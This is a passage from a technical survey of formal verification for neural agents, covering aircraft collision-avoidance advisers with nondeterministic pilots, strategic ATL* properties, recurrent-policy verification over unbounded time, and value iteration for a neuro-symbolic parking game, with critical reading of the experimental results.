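A pilot told to climb can do so gently or sharply, so this system, unlike the pendulum, can have several possible futures from the same starting state. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) studied this with one VerticalCAS adviser, smaller networks (five hidden layers of 20 units) and an intruder in level flight. They reduced the pilot's continuous range of accelerations to three values, for instance 1/4, 7/24 and 1/3 of the acceleration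 of gravity. They then checked whether the aircraft would be more than 100 feet apart vertically after exactly *k* seconds, whatever the pilot chose.

In one encounter, the intruder starts between 129 and 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending at 22.5 feet per second. The tool reported a violation after three seconds. The adviser says "climb" at every step and the pilot responds with the gentlest permitted acceleration, about 8 feet per second squared. The equation of motion then gives:

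| Second | Intruder relative to ownship (feet) | Ownship's climb rate (feet per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −129.0 | −22.50 |
| 1 | −110.5 | −14.45 |
| 2 | −100.1 | −6.40 |
| 3 | −97.7 | 1.65 |

If the pilot keeps accelerating, the gap is back above 100 feet one second later. The ownship spends four seconds inside the 100-foot zone when its initial descent rate is 28.5 feet per second, but never enters the zone when that rate is 19.5.

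To refute a safety property, the solver has to find one unsafe run, and the pilot's choices can be encoded in two ways. What Akintunde and colleagues call the monolithic encoding is a single program that contains all three versions of every transition. Three binary variables, exactly one of which must be 1, select one version. This program grew steadily, from 3,190 constraints for one step to 22,116 for six. Their compositional encoding uses a separate program for every sequence of choices. Six steps need 3⁶ = 729 programs, but each is simpler, several processors can work on them in parallel, and the search ends as soon as one program has a solution.

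In these first experiments, many programs worked better than one. The property holds for the descent at 19.5 feet per second, so the solver has to exclude every run. The single program took 23 seconds for three steps and exceeded the two-hour limit at four. The separate programs, running in parallel, took 40 seconds for four steps and about 13 minutes for six.

The journal version, *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021), reversed this ranking. The single program now settled four steps of the same encounter in 0.14 seconds and ten steps in 0.48 seconds, while the separate programs took almost three minutes for ten steps. The new version computed much tighter bounds for all variables and left out the networks for any previous advisory that the bounds excluded. The researchers also used a newer release of Gurobi and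 a slightly different computer, but these can hardly explain a speed-up of more than 50,000 times.

However, the bounds become loose near the boundary between safe and unsafe encounters, where small differences in the starting state lead to different outcomes. For a descent at 40 feet per second, the single program took 29 minutes to check ten steps. At 43.5 feet per second, neither encoding finished ten steps within an hour.

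On a nine-tile version of the frozen lake from the previous section, the ranking reversed again. Proving that the agent avoids the two holes for eight steps took 10 seconds with separate programs and 58 minutes with the single program. Because the agent may slip to either side, the single program has to allow for three tiles after one move, and its bounds soon admit almost any position. Each separate program fixes the direction of every slip, so the agent's tile is known exactly at every step. For a system this small, though, a table is better. Nine runs of the network give the whole graph, and since the agent can reach any reachable tile within eight moves, the table would also show that it never falls in.

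### What one pilot can bring about

With two pilots, one can also ask what one of them can ensure alone, which is the kind of question that ATL expresses. Akintunde and colleagues use a bounded form of ATL*, in which every formula has a fixed time horizon:

φ ::= *p* | φ ∨ φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩Xᵏ φ | ⟦Γ⟧Xᵏ φ

Here *p* is a basic fact, such as "the vertical gap exceeds 100 feet", and Γ is a group of agents, which may include the environment. The formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩Xᵏ φ means that the group can bring about φ at step *k*, and ⟦Γ⟧Xᵏ φ means that it cannot prevent φ at step *k*. These formulas can express a bounded "until", since "the group can keep φ true until ψ, within *k* steps" means "ψ is true now, or φ is true now and the group can do the rest within *k* − 1 steps".

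They checked two properties for one to five steps:

- ⟨⟨own⟩⟩Xᵏ safe: the ownship's pilot can ensure a gap of more than 100 feet after *k* seconds.
- ⟦int⟧Xᵏ safe: the intruder's pilot cannot prevent such a gap.

The first property implies the second, but not the other way round. Suppose the aircraft are level and each pilot must either climb or descend. The intruder cannot force a conflict, because whichever action it takes, the aircraft stay apart if the ownship's pilot does the opposite. But the ownship's pilot has no single action that works against both of the intruder's.

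A formula over *k* steps is equivalent to *k* nested one-step formulas, so only one step needs encoding. "The group can bring about φ" means that at least one of the group's joint actions leads to φ for every combination of actions by the others. The program encodes "at least one" as a disjunction, using binary variables that switch on one set of constraints, as with the single pilot's accelerations. "Every" becomes a conjunction, so all the sets of constraints must hold at once, each with its own copy of the next state. ⟦Γ⟧ reverses the order and means that for every joint action of the group, the others have some response that leads to φ.

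As in the single-agent work, the solver receives the negation of the property and searches for a starting state that satisfies it. The negation of the ownship's property is that, for each action the ownship can take, the intruder has a response that leads towards a gap of 100 feet or less.

Akintunde and colleagues gave each pilot two choices at every step, which makes four pairs of actions, so the first step needs four copies of the transition. The program must then track two next states, one for each action of the ownship, and each needs four copies in the second step. Five steps need 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 124 copies. For plain safety over all runs, the solver would only have to find one bad run, so 4 copies per step, or 20 in total, would be enough.

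Every copy also contains both advisers' networks. If the previous advisories are known, each copy needs one network per pilot, which makes 630 ReLU units per copy and about 78,000 across 124 copies. If any previous advisory is possible, each copy needs all nine networks for each pilot, and the total is about 703,000. The computed bounds fix many of these units in advance, but the solver has to decide the rest.

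The number of separate programs grows even faster, because the compositional encoding writes one for every possible intruder plan. A violation of the ownship's property is a plan that gives the intruder's response to each ownship action in every situation that can arise. Such a plan contains two responses in the first step, four in the second and eight in the third. The intruder's property needs fewer programs because there the intruder must choose before the ownship does, so a plan contains only one decision in the first step, two in the second and four in the third.

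| Steps | Copies of the transition in the single program | Separate programs, ownship's property | Separate programs, intruder's property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 28 | 16,384 | 128 |
| 4 | 60 | 1.07 billion | 32,768 |
| 5 | 124 | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 billion |

### How hard the problem is in general

Some of this growth comes from the problem rather than the encoding. For a system without choices, such as the pendulum, deciding whether it can reach a given set of states in a fixed number of steps is NP-complete. Finding a bad starting state may take exponential time, but running the system from that state confirms it quickly. Similarly, checking bounded safety for one agent in a branching environment is coNP-complete, because a counterexample is just a starting state and one run.

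A counterexample to a strategic property is a tree of responses, which can be exponentially large. Akintunde and colleagues prove that checking neural interpreted systems against bounded ATL* is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The proof uses formulas of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that ...". The system sets one variable at each step, and the property requires the formula to come out true on all branches for an "every" variable and on at least one branch for a "there is" variable.

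They also prove that the problem is in coNEXPTIME, which gives an upper bound. If the property fails, a solution to the single program shows the failure. This solution may be exponentially large, but a computer can check it in exponential time. The exact difficulty between these two bounds is open. If it were enough to consider starting states with a short description, the problem would be PSPACE-complete. All these results assume a fixed number of steps, without which the problem is undecidable.

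### What VENMAS found, and where it stopped

The tool for these experiments is VENMAS, written in Python, again with Gurobi as the solver. Every encounter begins 25 seconds before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation, with both advisers at "clear of conflict", the ownship descending at 5 feet per second and the intruder climbing at 5. The intruder's height relative to the ownship is within 2 feet of −30, 10, 50 or 90 feet. These are the times in seconds for the ownship's property, with the separate programs running in parallel (a dash means that the run exceeded the limit of one hour):

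| Start (feet) | Encoding | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | single | 0.04 | 0.53 | 303 | – | – |
| −30 | separate | 0.33 | 1.67 | 104 | – | – |
| 10 | single | 0.08 | 4.17 | 994 | – | – |
| 10 | separate | 0.39 | 4.07 | – | – | – |
| 50 | single | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 3.20 | 9.63 |
| 50 | separate | 0.34 | 13.6 | – | – | – |
| 90 | single | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 3.40 | 9.22 |
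| 90 | separate | 0.48 | 13.9 | – | – | – |

No run with separate programs finished four steps for either property, because the number of programs grows too quickly with the number of steps. At 50 feet and two steps, one processor running the programs in sequence took 42 seconds for the ownship's 64 programs and 5.7 seconds for the intruder's 8, about 0.7 seconds per program in both cases. At three steps, it took 214 seconds for the intruder's 128 programs, or 1.7 seconds each. At that rate, the ownship's 16,384 programs would take over seven hours, and its 1.07 billion programs at four steps would take more than 50 years, or about seven years if divided evenly among eight processors.

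The single program avoids this explosion, but the number of steps it can check depends on the starting height. At 50 and 90 feet it checked five steps in under ten seconds, while at −30 and 10 feet it did not finish four. Akintunde and colleagues believe that tight bounds helped at 50 and 90 feet, because a solver can quickly show that a tightly bounded program has no solution, which means the property holds. This is plausible because at those heights the intruder is clearly above the ownship and the two are already moving apart, so each adviser probably gives the same advice throughout the four-foot starting range. Around 10 feet the aircraft are almost level, and around −30 feet they are about to cross, so a small difference in height may change an advisory. The bounds then have to allow for both possibilities, and the uncertainty grows with each step.

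Akintunde and colleagues suggest that separate programs are faster for −30 and 10 feet because the search can stop at the first program with a solution. Such solutions certainly exist for the shorter horizons. From 10 feet, even if both pilots accelerated apart at the maximum of 11.7 feet per second squared, the gap after two seconds would be at most 79 feet, so the property must be false. The measurements only partly support their suggestion. At −30 feet and three steps, the separate programs were about three times as fast as the single one, but at 10 feet they ran for more than an hour on a problem that the single program solved in 17 minutes. Akintunde and colleagues leave open which encoding is better in general, because it is hard to predict how long a solver will need for a given program.

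The results are more informative about the method than about the advisers. All the encounters start with a vertical gap of less than 100 feet, so a violation after one or two seconds only means that the pilots have not had time to separate. A proof for five steps shows only that the ownship can have a gap of more than 100 feet at one moment, 20 seconds before the aircraft meet. To cover the meeting itself, the program would need 25 steps, or about 134 million copies of the transition by the same count as above.

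The model also simplifies by giving each pilot only two choices. A real pilot can accelerate at any rate in a range, so the model under-approximates the real system's behaviour. A proof that the ownship can stay safe against two responses of the intruder therefore doesn't establish that it can stay safe against all of them. A pilot's strategy can also depend at each step on the whole global state, including the other aircraft's exact climb rate, even though the pilot's own state contains only a climb rate and an advisory. A later section covers strategies that use only what an agent perceives.

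Within the model, and apart from the solver's small numerical tolerance, VENMAS is sound and complete for any fixed number of steps, so the encoding adds no false alarms. No other tool at the time could check strategic properties of several agents with neural perception, so Akintunde and colleagues had nothing to compare it with.

Later work relaxed two of the restrictions. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems (Extended Abstract)* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell) allows any number of agents, provided that all are copies of one template with a perception network and programmed rules. It checks a bounded fragment of CTL. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) removes the time limit for LTL properties and gives the agents memory, which the next section covers.

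## A lander and a team of landmark seekers: agents with memory and properties without a time limit

In the aircraft model, the only perception a pilot remembered was the last advisory, and the solver checked at most five seconds of flight. Hosseini and colleagues study agents that remember dozens of numbers from one step to the next, and some of their proofs hold for unlimited time. But their properties are simpler. They are written in LTL, which can express what happens on every run but not what one agent can ensure against another.

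### A network that chooses the action

In a neural interpreted system, a network computes the percept and programmed rules choose the action. Here the programmed part comes first. A fixed function, which the modeller writes down, turns the environment's state into the agent's observation, and a recurrent network does the rest:

policy : (observation, memory) → (action, new memory)

A recurrent network receives some of its own earlier outputs as inputs. These outputs serve as the agent's memory, which is its private state, and there is no percept in the sense used so far. In the lander example below, the agent observes two coordinates, an angle and two ground-contact signals, and its memory holds 64 numbers.

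The observation is exact by definition, so a proof rules out bad decisions but not bad perception. The observation function only has to be piecewise linear, so it could be a ReLU network, but the experiments do not include one. Counterexamples are also harder to read than in the aircraft model, where they show which advisory each pilot was following. Here they contain 64 real numbers with no agreed meaning, so the formulas mention only the environment.

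These agents have no choices either, because the network computes one action for each combination of observation and memory. All branching comes from the environment, such as wind, and from the range of starting states. The model assigns no probabilities to the wind, so a property has to hold for every wind the model allows, however unlikely.

### Following bounds from step to step

A MILP with one copy of the constraints per step still works for a fixed number of steps, but the memory is the hardest part to encode compactly. In 2019, Akintunde, Kevorchian, Lomuscio and Pirovano unrolled the recurrent network into a feed-forward network that processes the whole history at once, which becomes very large as the history gets longer. In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2023), Hosseini and Lomuscio instead made the memory at each step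 a variable and added constraints linking it to the memory one step earlier, so the MILP grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

The 2025 method adds bound propagation through time. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for every variable at step 0. It passes these limits through the observation function, the networks and the physics to get limits for step 1, then repeats this for each later step. If the final limits satisfy the property, the proof is complete, often within a fraction of a second. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the limits also allow combinations of values that never occur together.

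Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three ReLU units. At every step it receives two new inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

*y*₁ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*z* = ReLU(*y*₁ − *y*₂ + previous *z*)

The memory *z* starts at 0, and the property is that *z* is at most 2 after a given number of steps. Taken separately, *y*₁ lies between 0 and 1 and *y*₂ between 0 and 2. The bounds therefore allow *y*₁ − *y*₂ to be as large as 1, and the upper limit on *z* rises by 1 at every step:

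| Step | Limits on *z* | Is *z* ≤ 2, by the limits? | True value of *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | yes | 0 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | yes | 0 |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | unknown | 0 |

The limits are too wide because they treat *y*₁ and *y*₂ as independent. In fact *y*₁ can be 1 only if *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₂ is 1, and then *y*₂ is 1 as well.

The exact method keeps this connection. Three steps involve nine ReLU units, so the MILP would normally need nine binary variables. The bounds fix three of them in advance, because *x*₁ + *x*₂ is never negative and *y*₂ therefore equals *x*₁ + *x*₂. If *x*₂ is at least *x*₁, then *y*₁ − *y*₂ is −2*x*₁, and otherwise it is −(*x*₁ + *x*₂). Neither can be positive, so *z* stays at 0 and the property holds at step 3.

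The tool tries the bounds alone first and calls the solver, again Gurobi, only if they fail.

### Why no method settles every question about unlimited time

The problem becomes undecidable without a time limit because a recurrent network can act as a general-purpose computer. A single real number can store a text of any length. For example, a unit that multiplies its old value by 10 and adds the next digit holds 314 after reading 3, 1 and 4. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) recounts how Siegelmann and Sontag used this kind of storage in 1995 to build a network of 886 units that can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

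That network's units clip their values to between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues replaced each unit with two ReLU units, since ReLU(*v*) − ReLU(*v* − 1) has the same effect. Their network contains two units whose values differ by 1 at the step when the simulated machine halts and are equal at all other steps. A checker that could always determine whether this difference eventually exceeds one half could also determine whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible. Hosseini and colleagues turn the network into an agent by giving it an environment that only copies the agent's last action into the environment's state.

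They also point out a mistake in an earlier proof by Akintunde and colleagues for agents without memory. That proof builds a discontinuous function from ReLU units, which is impossible because ReLU units are continuous and so is any finite combination of them. The conclusion still holds, because the environment can store the numbers that the agent would otherwise have to remember.

A real computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the system is technically finite. But 64 numbers of 32 bits each allow about 10⁶¹⁶ different memories, far too many to list.

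### Unrolling, loops and invariants

A finite computation can still answer many individual questions. The simplest approach is to unroll the first *k* steps, say 20. If every run reaches the goal within 20 steps, "eventually reaches the goal" is true. If some run leaves the safe region within 20 steps, "always stays in the safe region" is false. Otherwise the check is inconclusive, because a run may still reach the goal or leave the safe region after step 20.

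One way to refute "eventually" is to find a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier global state before reaching the goal, since the system could then repeat that stretch forever. The corridor robots that stand still from step 5 onwards are in the simplest such loop. With continuous states, every coordinate and every remembered number has to return exactly to its old value. Two overlapping ranges would not be enough to show this, so the search needs the exact method.

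As printed, however, the algorithm of Hosseini and colleagues only tests whether the sets of possible states at two steps overlap. Two different runs can cause such an overlap. Suppose a counter starts at 0 or 1 and rises by 1 at each step. The value 1 is then possible at both step 0 and step 1, but no run repeats a value, and every run eventually reaches 10. The solver should instead look for a single run that has the same state at both steps.

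To prove "always", one needs an invariant, a set of states that contains all the starting states and that the system never leaves. If every state in the set is safe, the system is safe forever. In the three-unit network, the single value *z* = 0 is an invariant, so *z* stays below 2 without any time limit. The tool searches for invariants from two directions:

- It starts with the initial states and adds the states that the system can reach next, until a step adds nothing new. For the three-unit network, this search ends after one step.
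- It starts with all conceivable states and computes where the system can be after one step, two steps and so on. If a disturbance of at most 8 halves at every step, it is at most 1 after three steps wherever it began, so only the first steps need a separate check.

The second search fails for the three-unit network. If *z* could start at 10 and both inputs were always 0, *z* would stay at 10 forever.

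Hosseini and Lomuscio's 2023 method used a simpler test for "always". It took the safe region itself as the candidate and checked whether the agent could leave it in one step. This test is sound, but it fails whenever the safe region contains states from which a crash is unavoidable, even if the agent never reaches them.

The next table shows what each method can do for four kinds of formula. The last formula, ψ R φ ("release"), means that φ must hold up to and including the step at which ψ first holds, or forever if ψ never does. An entry means that the method may succeed but is not guaranteed to.

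| Formula | Unrolling | Loop search | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| F φ (eventually φ) | prove | refute | refute |
| G φ (always φ) | refute | – | prove |
| ψ U φ (ψ until φ) | prove or refute | refute | refute |
| ψ R φ (ψ releases φ) | prove or refute | refute | prove |

An invariant refutes "eventually φ" by proving "always not φ". A loop cannot prove "always" when the environment has choices, because it describes only one of many possible runs.

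### Balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum

Hosseini and colleagues trained small recurrent policies for four standard simulated tasks. The physics of the first three includes sines and cosines, which they replaced with piecewise-linear approximations. A small error at each step can add up, so the approximation matters more when a property has no time limit. A proof applies to the original physics only if the model allows for that error. Each check could run for up to 10,000 seconds on a 16-core workstation.

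In the cart-pole task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The property is that the pole always stays within a given angle of vertical and the cart within 1 unit of the centre. The researchers tried angles from 4.5 to 18 degrees on three policies:

| Recurrent units | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| one layer of 16 | violation at every angle, found in the first or second step | 2 to 3 s |
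| one layer of 32 | proof for 4.5 degrees; time limit exceeded for 6 and 18 degrees | 41 s for the proof |
| two layers of 16 | proof for every angle | 5 to 12 s |

The result for 4.5 degrees settles the two checks that timed out, because a pole that always stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within 6 and 18. Running the strictest angle first would have made the other checks unnecessary. The running times in the last two rows differ although both policies have 32 units, so the number of units is a poor guide to running time.

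Some of these results don't seem to fit the usual version of the task, in which a step lasts a fiftieth of a second. A pole that starts upright cannot lean 18 degrees after one such step unless it is already turning very fast. Likewise, three of the proofs for the two-layer policy came from the search that starts with all states, which ended at depth 1. The stated positions range up to 4.8 units from the centre, and one step cannot bring a cart that far out back to within 1 unit. Presumably the model used other ranges or a longer step. The experiment shows that the tool can find invariants for recurrent agents, but the invariants it found may not hold for the standard cart-pole.

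The pendulum task tests an "eventually" property, that the agent swings the pendulum to within a given distance of the top from an uncertain starting position. These checks were much slower. With 10 recurrent units, the searches ended after 13 to 20 steps and took 32 to 183 seconds. With 20 units, they took between 36 minutes and almost two hours. With two layers of 10, only the check with the loosest target finished, after 2.4 hours. Bounds alone settled none of these cases. Because the starting position is a range, the problem with overlapping sets could also affect the refutations here, unless the program applies a stricter test than the printed algorithm.

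### The lander: three generations of method

In the lunar lander task, a spacecraft has to land between two flags in unpredictable wind. At each step its policy, with two recurrent layers of 32 units, fires one of three engines or none. The property is that the craft's tilt is below a given angle after exactly *t* steps. These are the times in seconds for an angle of 9 degrees (a dash means that the check exceeded the limit):

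| Step | Unrolled network (2019) | Memory as a variable (2023) | The same with bounds (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 6.7 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 437 | 27.1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 7,972 | 80.4 | 49.6 |
| 6 | – | 99.7 | 72.3 |
| 8 | – | 394 | 287 |
| 10 | – | 2,241 | 553 |

The largest gain came from no longer unrolling the network, which made the check at step 5 about a hundred times faster. Using bounds settled the first two steps almost instantly. From step 4 on, the bounds made the exact method 1.3 to 4 times faster, depending on the step and the angle. Hosseini and colleagues say the new method is about ten times faster than the 2023 method, which overstates the improvement for these later steps. At step 10, the new method took 396 to 553 seconds for the three angles they tried.

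Ten steps is still a short time for a lander, since a landing usually takes hundreds. The comparison also uses only one policy, which the researchers trained themselves. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that there are no standard benchmarks for properties that span several steps, and that most tools check only a single decision, so it is hard to tell how the method would rank on policies trained by other groups.

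### Two and four landmark seekers

In the last task, two or four agents move around a square and try to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. Each agent observes the positions of all agents and landmarks, and has its own policy with two recurrent layers of 8 units. The starting positions can be anywhere in the square. The properties concern only the first agent:

- Stability: within *t* steps, the agent reaches a landmark and then stays at one for *t* steps.
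- Liveness: at each of the next *t* steps, the agent is at most *t* steps away from being at a landmark.

Because one time limit is nested inside the other, the formulas for *t* = 9 cover 18 steps. With four agents, the program then contains 1,152 recurrent units. This number grows only in proportion to the number of agents and the number of steps, whereas the strategic properties of the two pilots doubled the number of copies at every step. The solving time still grew almost exponentially with *t*.

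Hosseini and colleagues report that stability holds and liveness fails for this task. But stability implies liveness, because an agent that reaches a landmark within *t* steps and stays for *t* more is never more than *t* steps away from being at one. Either a verdict or a label must therefore be wrong. The running times are still useful as a measure of how much computation the checks require.

### Other routes past the time limit

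Several works from 2026 address the same two difficulties, memory and unlimited time. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute the exact set of states that a recurrent system can reach after *t* steps, or from which it can reach a given target, again without unrolling. They model the physics itself as a recurrent network. To limit the computation, the user sets a maximum number of binary variables, and the method replaces some of the undecided ReLU units with a simpler relaxation. It ranks these units by the area of the triangle of values that the relaxation allows. For the cart's unit from the first section, with bounds of −2 and 5, this area is 5. The result is exact if the maximum is high enough and an over-approximation otherwise.

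This analysis still covers a fixed number of steps. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on a drug delivery system, identifies the usual obstacle to covering more, which is that approximation errors compound from step to step, as they did in the widening limits on *z*. A barrier certificate removes the need to follow each step. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes it as a function that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones and proves by induction that no run goes from one to the other. For the three-unit network, the function can be *z* itself, because *z* starts at 0 and never rises, and it is above 2 in every unsafe state.

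For larger systems, such a function is hard to find. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) describes one approach, which is to train a second neural network as the candidate and then have a solver check it over the whole state space. This check normally requires a known model of the physics. In another approach, an engineer uses a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that any controller that stays within certain limits is safe forever. A verifier for single decisions then only has to show that the network stays within those limits. *Vancomycert* reports that earlier researchers have demonstrated this on airborne collision avoidance.

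In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Marzari and Marchesini give up certainty and estimate how often a policy would take a bad action for a given observation, with a chosen margin of error and level of confidence. They object that ranges for the memory include many values that no actual history could produce, which leads to false alarms. Instead, they run the policy, train a classifier to recognise memories that can really occur, and sample from these. For a team, they check each agent separately and report the worst agent's result. This keeps the amount of computation low, but it judges only single decisions by single agents, so it can miss the problem when two robots each make a reasonable move into the same gap.

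## Two cars competing for a parking space: dividing continuous space by what the network reports

When two cars head for the same parking space, the best move for each depends on what the other does, so checking them separately makes little sense. The two pilots' best moves also depended on each other, but their model had no probabilities and covered a fixed number of steps. In *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) allow for chance and set no time limit. The cars' positions stay continuous, but the network has only finitely many outputs, which can be enough to reduce the game to a finite one.

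### A game with chance and perception

In a concurrent stochastic game, all players choose their actions at the same moment, and their choices together determine how likely each possible next state is. The neuro-symbolic version has two agents and is built like a neural interpreted system, with these changes:

- Chance determines each agent's next private state, with probabilities that depend on its current private state and percept and on both agents' actions.
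- The perception function receives both agents' private states, and not only the agent's own.
- Private states and percepts come from finite sets, so only the environment could store a pilot's climb rate, for instance.

The environment's state is still a list of real numbers, and it changes without chance.

### The parking game

Yan and colleagues use a square, four units wide, that contains two parking spots. A red and a blue car can each move half a unit up, down, left or right, but a car stays where it is if the move would take it outside the square. The network maps a point's coordinates to one of 16 cells in a four-by-four grid. It runs once for each car, so a percept is a pair of cells, and both cars receive the same pair. A car may also choose to park when its percept puts it in the same cell as a spot.

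The red car's private state is the spot it is aiming for. If it perceives that the blue car is closer to that spot and both cars move towards it, the red car picks again between the two spots with equal probability. The blue car stores no private information.

At every step the red car receives a reward that depends on its percept:

| What the red car perceives | Reward |
|---|---|
| It has not reached its spot, and both cars are in the same cell (a crash) | −1,000 |
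| It is in its spot's cell, and so is the blue car | 500 |
| It is in its spot's cell without the blue car | 1,000 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The red car maximises the total and the blue car minimises it, so the game is zero-sum. A reward *k* steps ahead counts 0.6ᵏ times as much as one now. This discount has the same effect as ending the game with probability 0.4 after every step.

### Perception regions

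A perception region is a connected set of environment states in which all agents receive the same percepts. Yan and colleagues find these regions for two perception functions by computing the pre-image of each network output, meaning the set of inputs that produce it.

One is a linear classifier whose boundaries are the grid lines at 1, 2 and 3 in each direction. A point exactly on a line belongs to the cell to its left or below it. Each car can be in any of 16 squares, so the two cars have 16 × 16 = 256 regions. The red car's choice of spot doubles this to 512.

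The other is a neural network with one hidden layer of 10 ReLU units. Each unit switches between zero and positive along a straight line, and 10 lines cut a square into at most 56 pieces. Within a piece, all 16 output scores are linear, so the points where one particular score is highest form a convex polygon. Each car therefore has at most 56 × 16 = 896 polygons. Neighbouring polygons with the same output merge, so the number of regions is probably much smaller. Their boundaries are generally slanted and bent, whereas those of the linear classifier form a grid.

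### How the actions divide the regions further

Two states in the same perception region can still lead to different regions after the same action. Suppose the red car is in the second row of the regular grid, at a height of 1.2 or 1.7. The percept is the same at both heights, but "up" takes the car from 1.2 to 1.7, which is still in the second row, and from 1.7 to 2.2, which is in the third. If a finite model had one state for the whole row, that state and the action would not determine the next row.

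Computing pre-images again, this time through the car's motion, solves this problem. Moving the boundary at 2 back by half a unit gives a new line at 1.5, which divides the second row. The other boundaries and actions add lines at 0.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and the same happens sideways, so each car now has an 8 × 8 grid. For any given pair of actions, all states in a region of this finer division lead to the same regions with the same probabilities.

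Repeating the procedure adds no new lines, because moving these lines by half a unit puts them on existing ones. The result is an ordinary finite game with 64 × 64 = 4,096 regions for two cars, or 8,192 when the choice of spot is included.

The number depends heavily on how the step length fits the cells. With steps of 0.3 units, the lines would be 0.1 units apart, giving each car 40 × 40 = 1,600 regions and the whole game 5.12 million.

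Slanted boundaries can produce far more regions than a regular grid. A car that moves in steps of half a unit can get from any point in one half-unit tile to the corresponding point in every other tile, so a boundary inside one tile must be copied into all 64. The regular grid has no boundaries inside tiles, because they all run along the tiles' edges. Suppose instead that a trained network's boundaries cross 30 of the tiles, with one straight line in each. Every tile then contains 30 lines, which can cut it into as many as 466 pieces. That makes up to about 30,000 regions for one car and about 890 million for two, before we count the choice of spot.

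### Value iteration

The value of a state is the expected total that the red car can guarantee from there, whatever the blue car does. Yan and colleagues prove that this equals the lowest total to which the blue car can hold the red one, so it doesn't matter which of them has to commit to a strategy first. Value iteration approximates the value in rounds:

1. Set the value *V*₀ to zero everywhere.
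2. Divide the regions until, for each pair of actions, all states in a region lead to the same regions of the previous round.
3. Take one state from each region, compute its new value, and assign that value to the whole region.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values barely change.

The new value in step 3 is

*V*ₙ₊₁(*s*) = *r*(*s*) + 0.6 × max min E[*V*ₙ(*s*′)]

where *r* is the reward and E is the average over the possible next states *s*′. The maximum is over the red car's probabilities for its actions, and the minimum is over the blue car's.

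The cars need probabilities because they choose at the same moment. Suppose that both can move up or right, that they crash if they choose the same direction, and that the next regions currently have these values:

| | Blue moves up | Blue moves right |
|---|---|---|
| Red moves up | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Red moves right | 0 | −1,000 |

If the red car always moved up, or always right, the blue car could do the same, and the red car would get −1,000. If the red car moves up with probability 1/3, it gets −333 on average whichever way the blue car moves, and no other probability guarantees more. The current state gives no reward, so the new value is 0.6 × (−333) = −200. The algorithm solves a small linear program like this, with up to 25 pairs of actions, for every region in every round.

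The number of regions grows because each round accounts for one more move. *V*₁ is the reward, so the perception regions are enough. *V*₂ depends on what happens after one move, *V*₃ on what happens after two, and every extra move can bring in boundaries from further away. On the regular grid, no new boundaries appear after *V*₂. With the trained network, they could keep appearing until *V*₁₅, since the two most distant tiles are 14 moves apart. If the cars could also take steps of a second length, and the ratio of the two lengths were irrational, new boundaries could keep appearing forever. Each round would still have finitely many regions, but Yan and colleagues note that deciding when to stop becomes difficult.

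The discount does limit how many rounds are necessary for a given accuracy. No reward exceeds 1,000 in size, so no total can exceed

1,000 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ...) = 1,000 / (1 − 0.6) = 2,500

The initial guess of zero is therefore wrong by at most 2,500. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most 0.6, because the formula uses the previous values only after multiplying them by 0.6. The error can still be 1.18 after 15 rounds but is at most 0.71 after 16, so 16 rounds are needed to guarantee an error below 1. With a discount of 0.9 it would take 88 rounds, and with 0.99 it would take 1,146.

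### What the program computed

Yan and colleagues ran value iteration on the regular grid with a tolerance of one millionth. It finished after 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds, and the final division was the 8 × 8 grid for each car. A round took 83 seconds on average, so the 16 rounds needed for an error below 1 would have taken about 22 minutes. Yan and colleagues also show a map of the trained network's regions but give no solving time for that network. The experiment therefore tests the division into regions and the game solving, but not how well the method works with a neural network's boundaries.

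The value is higher the closer the red car is to its spot. In one half-unit tile near the top of the square, the car can't avoid a crash, so its best strategy is to move left to delay it, because the penalty for crashing one step later is 600 instead of 1,000. In another tile, its best strategy is to move right to meet the condition for picking a new spot.

These values are a poor measure of safety. A crash ten steps ahead lowers the value by only about 6 points. A crash also doesn't end the game, so a run with a crash now and undisturbed parking ever after has a value of −1,000 + 0.6 × 2,500 = 500 points. "Crash" means only that the red car perceives both cars in the same cell, so two cars 1.4 units apart in opposite corners of a cell have crashed, while two that almost touch across a boundary have not. The reward could be based on the true positions instead, but that would add more boundaries.

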